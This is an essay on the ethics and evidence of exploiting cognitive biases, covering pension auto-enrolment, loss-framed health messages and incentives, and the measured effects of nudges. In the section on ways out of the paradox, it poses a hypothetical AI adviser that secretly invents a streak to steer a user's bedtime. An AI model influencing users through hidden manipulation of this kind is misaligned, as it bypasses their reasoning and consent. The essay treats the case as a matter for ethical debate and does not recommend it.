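# Using people's cognitive biases for their own good

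## What does it mean to use a bias for someone's own good?

Psychologists and economists have catalogued many ways in which people reliably choose badly. People put things off, stick with what they already have, and mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. Anyone who knows these habits can use them to steer other people. Often the steering serves whoever does it, as when a company offers a free trial and counts on customers forgetting to cancel. But some steering seems to leave people better off, and the usual example is the workplace pension.

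British employers have to enrol eligible staff in a pension scheme and take contributions from their pay, but staff may leave the scheme. A worker, Ruth, might rather have the money now. *Opting out*, from The Pensions Regulator, says she cannot opt out until her employer has enrolled her. She must then get a notice from the scheme, because her employer is not allowed to be involved in the decision. She has to sign the notice below a statement that she may have a lower income when she retires, and hand it in. If she does this within a month, she gets back everything she has paid. After that she can still stop paying, but whether she gets the earlier money back depends on the scheme. If she opts out, her employer will normally re-enrol her after about three years.

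Opting out is not hard, and some schemes let staff do it online. Ruth means to opt out but never does, though she would if it took a single click. The month for opting out passes, she stays enrolled for years, and at sixty-seven she is glad to have a pension. Nine in ten eligible employees were saving in 2025, with opt-out rates of around 11 to 12 per cent, according to official figures in Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher*. Those figures do not separate people like Ruth from those who stay because they want to save.

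Did anyone wrong Ruth? The question needs some vocabulary first.

### The terms

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to judge or choose in a way that departs from a stated standard of good reasoning. In Ruth's case the standard can be modest, because she does not spend half an hour on a form that would get her money she values far more than that time. This is inertia, which Cass Sunstein, the Harvard legal scholar who has done most to defend this kind of steering, says "undoubtedly counts as a behavioral bias" (Sunstein (2018), in *Misconceptions about nudges*). Present bias, which means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now, may explain why she wants to leave at all. The standard has to be stated because people disagree about it. Mongin and Cozic (2018), in *Rethinking nudge*, see no argument for calling a preference for the status quo a failure of reason, and some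 psychologists hold that many supposed biases are sensible rules of thumb.

A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing, which for Ruth is membership of the scheme. Choice architecture is the broader term, covering the order, wording, defaults and layout of a set of options. A cafeteria has a choice architecture whether it puts the fruit or the brownies in front.

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that steers people while leaving every option open, easy and cheap to take. The word comes from *Nudge*, a 2008 book by Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. Automatic enrolment counts as a nudge because Ruth can leave by filling in a form, but taxes and bans do not. *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism* (Hansen, 2016) recounts that when Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, described his ban on large soda cups as a nudge, Thaler replied on Twitter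 that a ban is the opposite of one.

Paternalism means influencing people's choices for their own good, in the belief that they would otherwise choose badly. In *The Storrs Lectures*, Sunstein (2013) calls it hard when it attaches material costs to a choice, such as a fine for not wearing a seatbelt, and soft when it attaches none, as in a campaign urging people to exercise. The line between them is blurry, since a frightening enough warning can influence people more than a charge of a few cents.

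Libertarian paternalism is the view that institutions may steer people toward their own good as long as those people stay free to choose otherwise. Thaler and Sunstein at first wanted to measure that good "as objectively as possible". Hansen points out that by 2008 they had switched to making people better off "as judged by themselves". The change makes it harder to say what is good for Ruth, because her judgment at sixty-seven conflicts with the one she made at thirty.

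The last term, manipulation, is the most contested. Sunstein thinks philosophers have broadly converged on defining it as influence that subverts a person's capacity for rational deliberation. For example, a salesman manipulates a customer when he invents a deadline so that the customer won't stop to think.

### Removing a bias, blocking it, triggering it

Someone who knows that people are prone to inertia or haste, and who wishes them well, can do three quite different things about it.

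One response to a bias is to try to remove it. An employer can teach staff how retirement contributions grow over forty years, or send a reminder on the day a form is due. The reminder only helps people remember that day, while the lesson, if it sticks, also helps with later decisions such as choosing a mortgage. Opponents of paternalism tend to favour lessons. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, describes some who would replace automatic enrolment with financial education.

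A policy can also leave the bias alone and block its effect. A cooling-off period doesn't make buyers less rash, but it lets those who signed in a rush cancel within some number of days. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) gives the example of car parks where the exit gate stays shut until drivers have taken back their credit cards, so that even forgetful drivers keep them.

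Or one can trigger the bias and use it to lead people to a useful outcome, as the pension default does. Inertia would have kept Ruth out of a scheme she had to join, but because she is enrolled unless she opts out, it keeps her in. The default changes the effect of her inertia without changing its strength. Hausman writes that paternalistic nudges of this sort rely on "the same cognitive mechanisms that create" the flaws they are meant to correct.

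Here, "bias exploitation" means triggering, which is influence that works because the person has a bias and would fail, or work less well, without it. A cooling-off period doesn't count, even though it too does nothing for a buyer who was never rash. Rashness is the reason for having the period, but the buyer gets out of the contract by having second thoughts, which are ordinary reasoning with more time. Ruth stays in the scheme through inertia, without any reasoning. If she dealt with her post promptly, she would be out within the month.

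Mongin and Cozic show that whether a measure counteracts a bias is independent of whether it exploits one, so a measure can do both. An information campaign can counteract a bias without using one. A vaccination campaign that quotes the success rate instead of the equivalent failure rate uses people's sensitivity to wording to benefit their health, without trying to correct that sensitivity.

Some measures exploit one bias to counteract another. Save More Tomorrow, a scheme that Thaler devised with the economist Shlomo Benartzi, ties increases in saving to future increases in income. People with present bias readily believe that they will save later, but fail to do so when the time comes. The scheme uses their willingness to promise future saving to overcome this failure. A default can likewise use inertia to counteract present bias. So even if automatic enrolment counteracts one bias, it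 may also exploit another.

### Many nudges exploit nothing

A satellite navigation device is a nudge on Sunstein's definition because it recommends a route that the driver may ignore. It doesn't exploit a bias, since even a driver with flawless judgment can get lost. A label warning that a dish contains nuts or shellfish doesn't exploit one either, because it works by giving the diner a fact. Even where a bias is present, a nudge need not exploit it. Sunstein (2024) observes that a reminder, for example, responds to inattention without exploiting it.

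Sunstein cites such cases in reply to critics who say that nudges exploit people's biases, and the charge does fail against nudges in general. Some writers avoid the problem by defining "nudge" more narrowly. Hansen reserves it for influences that work by making use of biases, habits and similar limits, which would exclude the label. Hausman also prefers a narrower sense, because the broad one includes both a course in decision theory and slipping valium into a rich uncle's dinner before asking him for a loan.

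For Ruth it makes little difference which definition is right. On the broad definition, most nudges may well be innocent, but a pension default works differently from a shellfish warning, so the warning's innocence doesn't show that the default is innocent too. The narrow definition excludes the warning but still includes the default. Defaults that rely on inertia therefore need their own defence. Sunstein concedes that defaults work partly through inertia, though he considers "exploit" a loaded word and prefers "take account of".

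### Three claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty fits into three short claims:

1. Influence that works by exploiting a bias is illegitimate.
2. Automatic enrolment works by exploiting a bias.
3. Automatic enrolment is legitimate.

"Legitimate" here means that whoever exerts the influence does not wrong the person influenced. Anyone who accepts two of the three claims must reject the third. For example, if exploiting a bias is always illegitimate, and automatic enrolment exploits one, then automatic enrolment is illegitimate, however good the pension.

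Yet each claim is attractive on its own. Using a weakness in someone's thinking to get a result seems to bypass their judgment, and most people would resent a salesman who did it. Ruth's case seems to be as clear an example of inertia as any. Few people think her employer has done anything shameful. Even Hausman, who harshly criticizes much of the theory behind nudging, thinks there is good reason to encourage firms to make pension contributions the default.

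The claim that exploiting a bias is illegitimate also appeals to people who want a test for unacceptable influence by AI systems. They cannot forbid all influence, because an assistant that answers a question about mortgages influences the person who asked, and should. A test based on bad intentions may have nothing to examine, because, as Klenk (2025) notes in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, such systems can influence people without any identifiable human intention that accounts for it. A test based on harm requires someone to know what is good for each user, which might take years to find out. A ban on exploiting biases depends only on how the influence works. An examiner could at least check a transcript for whether a reply gave the user a reason or, for example, played on their fear of missing out.

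The ban also has no exception for good causes, which some people will see as an advantage. Klenk argues that persuasion aimed at better health or learning may still use manipulative means, and that it remains ethically problematic if it bypasses the person's reasoning or consent. But a rule strict enough to stop a well-meaning chatbot from doing this would, read literally, also stop Ruth's employer.

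### Four ways out

The most direct repair is to add a paternalistic exception, which permits exploiting a bias when doing so serves the person's own interest. This explains why the pension default seems so different from the free trial that turns into a paid subscription. Both rely on inertia, but the default benefits the person while the trial benefits the company. The exception needs an account of what a person's interest is and who gets to judge it. Ruth at thirty would have disputed the employer's answer.

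Another repair replaces the test of benefit with a test of consent or openness. On this view, exploiting a bias is a problem because the person has not agreed to it or does not know about it. Ruth got a letter telling her that she was in the scheme. Whether that is open enough depends on what must be disclosed. The letter could explain how to leave without mentioning that the policy works partly because people like her do not get round to leaving. Sunstein similarly observes that cafeteria customers can see that the fruit is in front but may not know why.

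Suppose an AI adviser notices that a user hates to lose a streak and, without telling him what it is doing, invents one to get him to bed on time. If he really is better off, the exception for benefit allows this, but a requirement of openness rules it out because the influence is hidden. Someone could require both benefit and openness.

One could also deny that defaults exploit a bias. Sunstein leans this way in preferring the phrase "take account of". One reason to think so is that a default simplifies life even for someone with no bias, who may reasonably have better things to do than compare pension schemes. Mongin and Cozic's doubts about whether attachment to the status quo is irrational would also support this view. But anyone who holds it must explain why Ruth stays when she wants to leave and, by her own reckoning, would gain from half an hour's effort.

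Finally, one can keep the strict principle and accept that automatic enrolment is wrong. This rejects only the method, and an employer could still try to get people to save by teaching them or by making every new worker tick yes or no. The principle does not rule out compulsion either. *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) distinguishes libertarian paternalists from antipaternalists, who would at most strengthen people's ability to choose, and from coercive paternalists, who favour mandates and bans. A law that took pension contributions from everyone would exploit no bias, since it would apply equally to people who sign up promptly and people who put it off. Someone who rejects automatic enrolment because it uses Ruth's inertia therefore still has to say whether giving her no choice would have been better.

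## Does automatic pension enrolment leave savers better off?

Nine in ten eligible British employees now save in a workplace pension, but that does not show that automatic enrolment made them better off. Some would have joined anyway, and some, like Ruth, would rather not be enrolled. Others may save so little, or borrow so much to keep up their spending, that they retire hardly richer than they would have without it. How common each case is depends partly on why people stick with the default.

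### Why people stay with a default

Defaults change choices well beyond pensions. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Jachimowicz and colleagues combined the results of 58 studies with 73,675 participants. They report in their Behavioral Scientist article, *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, that people offered two options choose the preselected one 27 per cent more often on average. The effect varied between studies, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one default.

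*Partitioning default effects* (2011) gives three explanations for why people keep a default. Changing takes effort, people may read the default as a recommendation, and the default can become the reference point from which they measure gains and losses.

Avoiding effort is often reasonable. At the American health-care and insurance company that Madrian and Shea (2000) studied in *The Power of Suggestion*, staff who wanted to join the pension had to choose a contribution rate between 1 and 15 per cent of pay and divide the money among nine funds. Someone might sensibly leave that for a quiet weekend, but the delay becomes a bias if they never get round to it even though joining would be worth far more to them than the weekend.

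Taking the default as advice can also be sensible, if the employer knows more about pensions than the worker does. Some staff at the same company had been hired before it introduced a default for new hires, a low-risk, low-return money market fund. Those who signed up for the pension after the default came in were much more likely to put everything into that fund than those who had signed up earlier. Inertia can't explain this, because they had to choose a fund themselves. They seem to have taken the default as advice, and it was poor advice for people saving over decades. Madrian and Shea suggest that employers may avoid riskier defaults because they fear the repercussions if the investments fall.

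Of the possible reasons people keep a default, its role as a reference point is the most likely to involve a bias. Workers who are already enrolled see leaving as the loss of a pension, while those who aren't see joining as a loss of pay. People tend to mind losses more than they value equal gains, so they may rank the same two options differently depending on where they start. Madrian and Shea cite car insurance in Pennsylvania, where full rights to sue were the default and 75 per cent of policies had them, compared with 20 per cent in New Jersey, where the default was a cheaper policy with restricted rights. Attachment to what one already has may be reasonable, as Mongin and Cozic hold, but a driver buying a first policy doesn't have one yet. Some of the gap between the states may still come from drivers who wanted to save themselves effort or took the default as advice.

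For pensions, the evidence suggests that defaults work mostly through effort and delay. In a 2019 draft of *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, the economist Taha Choukhmane found that participation fell when 86 American firms raised their default contribution rate. This fits the idea that opting out takes effort, since more people will make that effort when the default suits them less. If the default worked mainly as a reference point, a higher one should have drawn people upward. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling them by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, which the researchers attributed largely to present bias and the mental effort of thinking through different ways to save.

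Choukhmane estimates that the burden of changing a contribution rate, which can include attention and thought as well as paperwork, is equivalent to losing about $250 for a worker. Earlier estimates ran to thousands of dollars, which made inertia look very irrational. They were so high because they counted the tax relief and employer contributions that a worker missed by not joining as permanently lost, although the worker can recover much of that money by contributing more later. Some of what looks like bias in these studies may therefore be a reasonable decision to deal with the pension next year.

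### The arithmetic of putting things off

Present bias can lead workers to put off a small effort for a very long time. Suppose joining a scheme takes a worker 10 units of effort now, and each month's delay leaves them 3 units worse off later. The worker gives later effort and losses only 0.7 of their full weight.

Joining today feels like 10 units of effort. Joining next month means the same 10 units plus 3 for the lost month, but because both are in the future, they feel like 0.7 × 13 = 9.1. Waiting seems better, so the worker puts it off, expecting to join next month. Next month the effort is immediate again and the comparison is the same. After two years the worker has lost 24 × 3 = 72 units to avoid an effort of 10.

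The worker mistakenly expects to act next month. Someone who foresaw a delay of even two months would compare 10 with 0.7 × 16 = 11.2 and join today. Madrian and Shea draw on a model like this by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, in which people who misjudge their own future behaviour can put off an easy task for years.

Fairly small changes to the numbers end the delay. If joining took 6 units of effort, waiting would feel like 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, and the worker would join at once. If the effort were still 10 but each month's delay cost 5, waiting would feel like 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, and the worker would again act. Delay of this kind therefore does harm when the monthly loss is modest, because a larger loss prompts people to act. With a modest loss, Ruth can stay enrolled for years although she could leave with a single click. One employer set its default at 12 per cent of pay, a rate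 at which workers earned no matching money. According to *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, only 25 per cent of employees had not opted out of that default after a year.

Suppose the employer instead enrols the worker by default. If the scheme suits the worker, the default saves them the 72 units and the effort of enrolling. But the worker might do better outside the scheme, perhaps because the contributions could be paying off expensive credit-card debt. Opting out takes effort worth 10 units now, each month in the scheme loses the worker 3 units later, and waiting feels like a loss of 9.1. This worker also plans to act next month, but stays for two years and loses 72 units. The default therefore keeps workers in the scheme whether or not it is good for them.

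Madrian and Shea doubt that many people are in this position. They argue that opting out is simple, and at the company they studied nearly everyone who opted out did so in the first month, after which participation held steady at around 85 per cent. The steady rate is limited evidence that people were content, because someone like Ruth would stay enrolled too. But before the company introduced the default, when workers had to sign up themselves, more of them did so the longer they stayed. If many of the enrolled workers had wanted to leave, some of them should also have got round to it. So most were probably content to be enrolled, though this doesn't rule out a minority like Ruth.

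### What the early studies found

Until 1 April 1998, staff at the company Madrian and Shea studied had to sign up for its 401(k), the standard American workplace savings account. From that date the company enrolled new hires at 3 per cent of pay unless they declined. It also let people join without a year's wait, but this seems to have made little difference. Among people who had worked there for three to fifteen months, 37 per cent of those hired in the year before the change were saving, compared with 86 per cent of those hired in the year after. Participation rose most among the people least likely to have joined on their own. It went from 13 to at least 80 per cent in the pay band where it had been lowest, and from 22 to 81 per cent among black employees.

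The low default rate probably led some employees to save less. Of the savers whom the company had enrolled, 76 per cent were contributing exactly the default 3 per cent of pay, a rate that only about one in ten savers chose when they had to pick for themselves. For someone who would otherwise have saved nothing, 3 per cent is an improvement. But Madrian and Shea calculate that about 12 per cent of new hires were contributing 3 per cent when, without the default, they would have joined anyway and chosen a different rate. Judging by earlier hires, most of them would have chosen a higher one.

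The average rate among savers fell from 7.4 to 4.4 per cent of pay. But the average across all staff, calculated by multiplying each rate by the share of staff who were saving, rose from about 2.7 to 3.8 per cent. Staff as a whole therefore saved more in the short run, though some individuals saved less.

Madrian and Shea also simulated the next twenty years. By the fourth year the average balance was higher under the old sign-up rule because, although fewer people saved, those who did saved at higher rates and in better-performing funds. At the 25th percentile, however, balances stayed higher under automatic enrolment until the nineteenth year. Madrian and Shea treat the simulation as a worst case because it assumes that nobody moves off the default, whereas the share of enrolled savers who had changed nothing actually fell from 92 to 57 per cent within fifteen months. Schemes have also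 improved their default funds. Beren (2026), in *The 30% Bonus*, reports that 67 per cent of savers with Vanguard, a large American pension administrator, now hold funds that adjust their investments to the saver's age.

Thaler and Benartzi write in Chicago Booth's *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis* that about three-quarters of American plans with automatic enrolment started people at 3 per cent, and that people could be "stuck for years" saving too little. To deal with low saving rates, they designed Save More Tomorrow, which ties higher contributions to future pay rises. Thaler said the aim was to help employees who "would like to save more, but lack the willpower", according to Chicago Booth's *Save More Tomorrow*.

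In the version that Thaler and Benartzi studied in 2004, members signed up knowingly, and their contribution rates then rose year after year. Inertia keeps the contributions rising, as it keeps Ruth in her scheme, but these savers chose the plan. Fewer people take part, however, when they have to sign up. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which about 25 per cent of employees got automatic increases when they had to ask for them, against about 85 per cent when increases were the default. The results for volunteers may also overstate the scheme's effect, because people who ask for help with saving might have saved more anyway.

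A worker who pays more into a pension may not save more overall, because they can run down a savings account by the same amount. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2014) examined this in *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowd-Out in Retirement Savings Accounts*, using 41 million observations covering the population of Denmark. Each dollar of tax subsidy raised total saving by only about one cent, because the people who responded mainly moved money they had already saved into the subsidized accounts. In the 2012 working paper, Chetty and colleagues class 85 per cent of people as passive savers, who ignore subsidies but save more when someone else makes contributions for them.

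When Danish workers had to pay more into pensions, they offset only about 30 per cent of the increase by saving less elsewhere or borrowing more. This is good evidence that people do not undo pension saving, but weaker evidence about automatic enrolment, because the Danish workers could not opt out.

### Why the long-run gain is smaller

Lawmakers have since acted on these findings. For plan years beginning in 2025 or later, the SECURE 2.0 Act requires most American 401(k) plans set up after 29 December 2022 to automatically enrol eligible employees and raise their contributions unless they opt out. Ten states also require employers without a 401(k) to enrol staff in individual retirement accounts.

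Beren reports that 94 per cent of eligible workers take part in Vanguard plans with automatic enrolment, against 64 per cent where workers must sign up. New hires contribute 12.1 per cent under automatic enrolment and 7.6 per cent where they must sign up. But employers that adopt automatic enrolment may differ from those that don't, for instance by paying more or by attracting people who would save anyway, so the default may not explain all of either gap.

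*Smaller than We Thought?* avoids that problem by comparing people hired by the same firms. Between 2005 and 2011 nine American firms introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases or both, but only for new staff. Choi and colleagues compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. They estimated that the policies raised saving by 2.6 per cent of income when they projected forward from the first year, as early research did, and assumed that 85 per cent of people would accept automatic increases. The estimate fell to 0.6 per cent when they used what people actually did over five years and subtracted what people lost or withdrew on leaving their jobs. For someone earning $40,000, that is $240 a year instead of $1,040.

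Much of the difference comes from people who were not automatically enrolled, who raised their contributions over time and closed much of the gap. Employees also refused automatic increases more often than earlier work had suggested. In a larger sample of 21 plans, 43 per cent of employees accepted the first increase and 29 per cent accepted the third. At Vanguard, around 60 per cent accepted, but even with Vanguard's rates the estimated gains were far below the early projections.

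Pension savings shrink further when workers change jobs. Workers who leave early often forfeit some of the employer's contributions, and on average leavers took 42 per cent of their balances in cash. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, which are the most likely to be cashed out. During the study, an employer could close an account holding less than $1,000 and send the worker a cheque without asking, and almost all the money in such accounts left the pension system. Choi and colleagues point to a model in which the present bias that makes automatic enrolment effective also makes people spend the money once they can reach it.

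The sample of nine firms is small, and many of their staff did not stay long. At some firms, 90 per cent of new hires had left within five years. The cash withdrawals also reflect American rules, since countries that rely on similar pension accounts usually lock the money away until retirement. Withdrawn money is not necessarily wasted. A worker who has just lost a job may have more need of $800 than a retired person will, even after paying income tax and, usually, a 10 per cent penalty on it. Choi and colleagues measure retirement saving and do not try to estimate whether people were better off overall.

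Choukhmane (2025) reaches a similar result in the published version of *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, using data from more than 100 American plans and a representative British panel. He finds the familiar jump in saving after twelve months, but much of it has disappeared by thirty-six months, and the average gain is modest. Inequality still clearly falls, because automatic enrolment raises saving most among people who would have saved least.

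The gain can also shrink when workers change jobs. While Britain was extending automatic enrolment from large employers to small ones, some workers moved from a firm that had enrolled them to one that did not yet have to. In the 2019 draft, Choukhmane finds that these workers were about 12 percentage points less likely to join the new firm's pension than colleagues who had not been enrolled by a previous employer. If automatic enrolment created a habit of saving, they should have been more likely to join. The difference disappears when the new employer also enrols workers automatically, so it should matter less in Britain now that small employers must do so too.

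### Borrowing to save

Contributions come out of pay, and some workers borrow to replace the money. When Britain extended automatic enrolment to about 160,000 employers with 2 to 29 staff, it randomized the order in which they had to start. Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024) used this to compare otherwise similar workers in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* Over the first 41 months, enrolment added £33 to £39 a month to the average worker's pension savings and £7 a month to unsecured debt such as overdrafts and personal loans, so borrowing offset about a fifth of the saving.

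Other effects were more encouraging. Loan defaults fell and credit scores rose slightly. Each month of enrolment also made people 0.05 percentage points more likely to have a mortgage, which adds to debt but is usually used to buy a house. *The effect of automatic enrolment on debt* (Beshears and Laibson, 2019) finds strong evidence that enrolment did not increase financial distress among the US Army's civilian employees, or their debt other than car loans and first mortgages. These findings give little sign that automatic enrolment pushes large numbers of people into financial trouble.

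Still, £7 a month is an average, which could come from many people each borrowing a little or from a few running up expensive overdrafts while their pension contributions continue. Those few would need very high pension returns to make up for the interest. But a British worker who opts out gives up an employer contribution worth at least 3 per cent of pay, so most people are better off opting out only if they have a strong reason, which can be expensive debt or a need for the money now.

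These studies suggest that automatic enrolment is unlikely to raise retirement saving much on average. It is also unlikely that most of the people it keeps in a scheme end up worse off, because many would have joined within a few years anyway and borrowing offsets only part of what they save. The people with most to gain are those, often on low pay, who would otherwise have saved little or nothing. Those who may lose are people who would have saved at a higher rate but settle for the default, and people with expensive debts who never opt out.

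Whether the policy is worthwhile overall depends on how much weight each of these people gets, and on whether the policymaker values the future more than savers do. In the 2019 draft, Choukhmane ran his model under different assumptions about both. If the policymaker discounts the future just as savers do and gives no extra weight to the poor, letting people sign up for themselves is better, because tax relief and employers' contributions already lead them to save too much for retirement. Automatic enrolment is better if the policymaker is more patient than savers or cares more about the lowest earners.

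## Do loss-framed messages and incentives improve health?

Loss framing describes an outcome as something people lose by not acting, instead of something they gain by acting. It relies on loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than equal gains, whereas a pension default keeps people saving mostly because leaving takes effort.

Health campaigns use loss framing in messages and in incentives. A loss-framed message changes only the wording, as when a leaflet tells smokers how many years they stand to lose by smoking instead of how many they could gain by quitting. A loss-framed incentive gives people money first and takes it back if they miss a goal. For example, an employer might credit a worker with $42 at the start of the month and deduct $1.40 for each day the worker walks too little. In trials, loss-framed messages have had little effect, while loss-framed incentives seem to have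 larger effects on the people who accept them.

### How much more does a loss weigh?

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, modelled loss aversion with a value function, which gives the weight of a gain or loss in someone's decision:

- For a gain of x dollars, the value is x^α.
- For a loss, where x is negative, the value is −λ(−x)^α.

The number λ (lambda) is how many times more a loss weighs than an equal gain. The exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly extra dollars matter less. When α is below 1, the second hundred dollars won or lost matter less than the first. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 2.25 for λ and 0.88 for α.

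If we set α to 1 for simplicity, losing a $1.40 daily reward has a value of −2.25 × 1.40 = −3.15, so it matters as much as gaining $3.15. In theory, an employer who takes back $1.40 gets the effect of a reward more than twice as large.

Later estimates vary. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and got an average λ of 1.955, which would make the $1.40 loss equal to a gain of $2.74. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) cites this figure along with two lower ones. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found a λ of 1.31 in 17 studies. Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed Brown and colleagues' data and got only 1.07 for lotteries with gains and losses of equal size, presented in no particular order. At 1.07, the loss equals a gain of $1.50, and loss framing would hardly be worth using. Since the highest and lowest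 of these figures come from the same data, much of the disagreement must be about which experiments measure loss aversion properly.

It can be reasonable to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Someone with no savings, for example, has good reason to fear losing $500 more than they hope to gain it. But in the walking scheme, workers receive the same money however the employer describes it. A worker who walks enough on 20 days out of 30 ends the month with $28, whether they earn $1.40 for each of those 20 days or start with $42 and lose $1.40 for each of the other 10. If good reasoning means making the same effort for the same payment, however it is described, then any extra walking under the loss version comes from a bias.

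### Warnings and promises

In 1997 the psychologists Alexander Rothman and Peter Salovey predicted that loss-framed messages would work better for encouraging detection, such as having a mammogram, and gain-framed messages for encouraging prevention, such as wearing sunscreen. If people simply gave more weight to losses than to gains, loss-framed messages should work better for every kind of health behaviour.

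The prediction comes from α. With α at 0.88, and leaving aside how the theory treats probabilities, a sure $100 has a value of about 57.5. A coin toss for $200 or nothing has half the value of $200, which is about 53, so people take the sure $100. If the amounts are losses, both values are negative and the coin toss is less bad, so people gamble. Rothman and Salovey reasoned that a mammogram feels like a gamble because it may find cancer, while sunscreen feels safe. Messages about losses should therefore make people more willing to have a mammogram, and messages about gains should make them more willing to use sunscreen.

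This argument doesn't depend on loss aversion, because λ multiplies both losses equally. It does require α to be below 1, which may not always be true. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which 24 per cent of the estimates for losses put α at 1 or above. At those values, describing outcomes as losses would give people no extra reason to gamble.

Trials give the prediction only weak support. O'Keefe and Jensen (2007) combined 93 studies of prevention messages and found that gain frames were slightly more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.03. That is roughly the difference between persuading 51.5% of people and persuading 48.5%, and it came mostly from messages about dental hygiene. In 2009 they reviewed 53 studies of detection messages and found a similarly tiny advantage for loss frames, mostly from messages about breast cancer. Gallagher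 and Updegraff (2012) reviewed 94 studies and looked separately at behavior. Gain frames did better for prevention, with a correlation of 0.083, or about 54% against 46%, but neither frame did better for detection.

Health organizations have framed anti-smoking messages in opposite ways. According to *Concrete Messages Increase Healthy Eating Preferences*, the American Cancer Society has recommended telling smokers how their circulation and lungs improve after they quit. The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) has run advertisements in which former smokers show what they lost, such as jaw bones or the ability to speak. Even if the CDC's advertisements worked better, the loss frame might not be the reason, because a missing jaw is also more vivid than better circulation.

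More recently, *Optimising the European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition* called the overall evidence uncertain, though it also notes that meta-analyses favour gain frames for prevention. A health department therefore has little evidence that trying to frighten people into wearing sunscreen would help them more than a leaflet with a positive message.

### Flu shots "reserved for you"

Vaccination trials can be large enough to detect effects that ordinary studies miss. Katherine Milkman and colleagues ran two "megastudies", which test many messages at once on a single population. *A guide to megastudies* describes one in which nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy patients got one of 22 sets of text messages or none. Every set raised vaccination. According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, repeated reminders were among the things that worked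 best, as was describing the shot as "waiting" for the patient. In the other, patients of two American health systems got one of 19 messages, or none, before a doctor's appointment. The three most successful messages said that a flu shot had been "reserved for you".

Telling patients that a vaccine is reserved for them may make it feel like their own, so that skipping it feels like a loss. *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders* (Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues, 2022) tested this by texting some patients that a shot was reserved for them and others that shots would be available. Vaccination rates were 34.6 per cent with "reserved", 33.2 per cent with "available" and 31.3 per cent with no text. The "reserved" text clearly did better than no text, but its 1.4-point lead over "available" could easily be due to chance. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about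 3.2 points or more, so a small effect of ownership remains possible.

Even if the effect were real, it would not show that loss aversion caused it, because the researchers also chose the wording to make vaccination seem the expected thing to do and to make patients feel they should return a favour. The response also differed by race. Compared with no message, the "reserved" text was associated with a vaccination rate five percentage points higher among white patients and two points lower among Black patients, though that fall could be chance.

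A Danish trial of 964,870 older people compared gain and loss framing more directly. The Hospitalist (2023) reports that one letter said vaccinations help end pandemics and urged people to protect themselves and their loved ones. Another warned that diseases can spread when too few people get vaccinated, putting recipients and their loved ones at risk. Although each version went to about 38,000 households, neither raised the vaccination rate above the 80.1 per cent among people who got only the health authority's usual letter.

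The most successful letter said that the vaccine also seems to protect against heart attacks and heart failure, and it raised vaccination by 0.89 percentage points. The researchers classed it as gain framing. But it also told people something they may not have known, so it may have worked without exploiting a bias.

A gain of 0.89 percentage points is small, but letters cost little to send. The researchers estimate that the same effect among Americans on Medicare would mean 500,000 more vaccinations and 66 fewer deaths a year. HealthDay's *Electronic Nudge for Flu Vaccination Does Not Improve Clinical Outcomes* (2024) reports that the letters that raised vaccination in the Danish trial did not improve people's health. This is weak evidence against the letters, since 0.89 points in a group of 38,000 is only about 340 extra vaccinations.

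Letters can do far more where fewer people get vaccinated to begin with. In *Electronic Nudges to Increase Influenza Vaccination in Patients With Chronic Diseases*, Johansen, Vaduganathan and colleagues (2024) studied Danes aged 18 to 64. Of those sent a letter, 39.6 per cent had the vaccine, against 27.9 per cent of those sent none. There were six kinds of letter, including a plain one and a loss-framed one (Lassen, Johansen and colleagues, 2024, *Electronic Nudge Letters to Increase Influenza Vaccination Uptake*), and all six raised the vaccination rate. The rate was 41.8 per cent for a letter sent twice and 39.8 per cent for one about the heart, which leaves an average of about 39 per cent for the other four. The loss-framed letter was one of those four, so it can't have done much better than the rest. Most of the effect seems to come from getting a letter at all.

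### How well do nudges work in general?

When researchers test nudges on a large scale, they often find effects of one or two percentage points, but published studies long suggested much larger ones. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* describes a 2022 analysis in which Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 published studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If that is right, the typical nudged person does more of the desired behaviour than about 67 per cent of people who were not nudged.

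But small studies give erratic results, and if journals mostly publish the ones that overestimate the effect, the average of published studies will be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data to correct for this. Some of their models estimated how likely different results were to be published, and others checked whether less precise studies reported larger effects. They gave more weight to the models that predicted the data best. The average effect fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each study. With effects of those sizes, the typical nudged person does more of what the nudge encourages than 52 or 54 per cent of people who weren't nudged.

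The corrected average was 0.01 or 0.02 for health nudges. For nudges that give or reword information, which include framed messages, it was zero with both methods. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* applied the same kind of correction to 89 studies that used social norms to encourage healthy behaviour, and the average effect disappeared there too.

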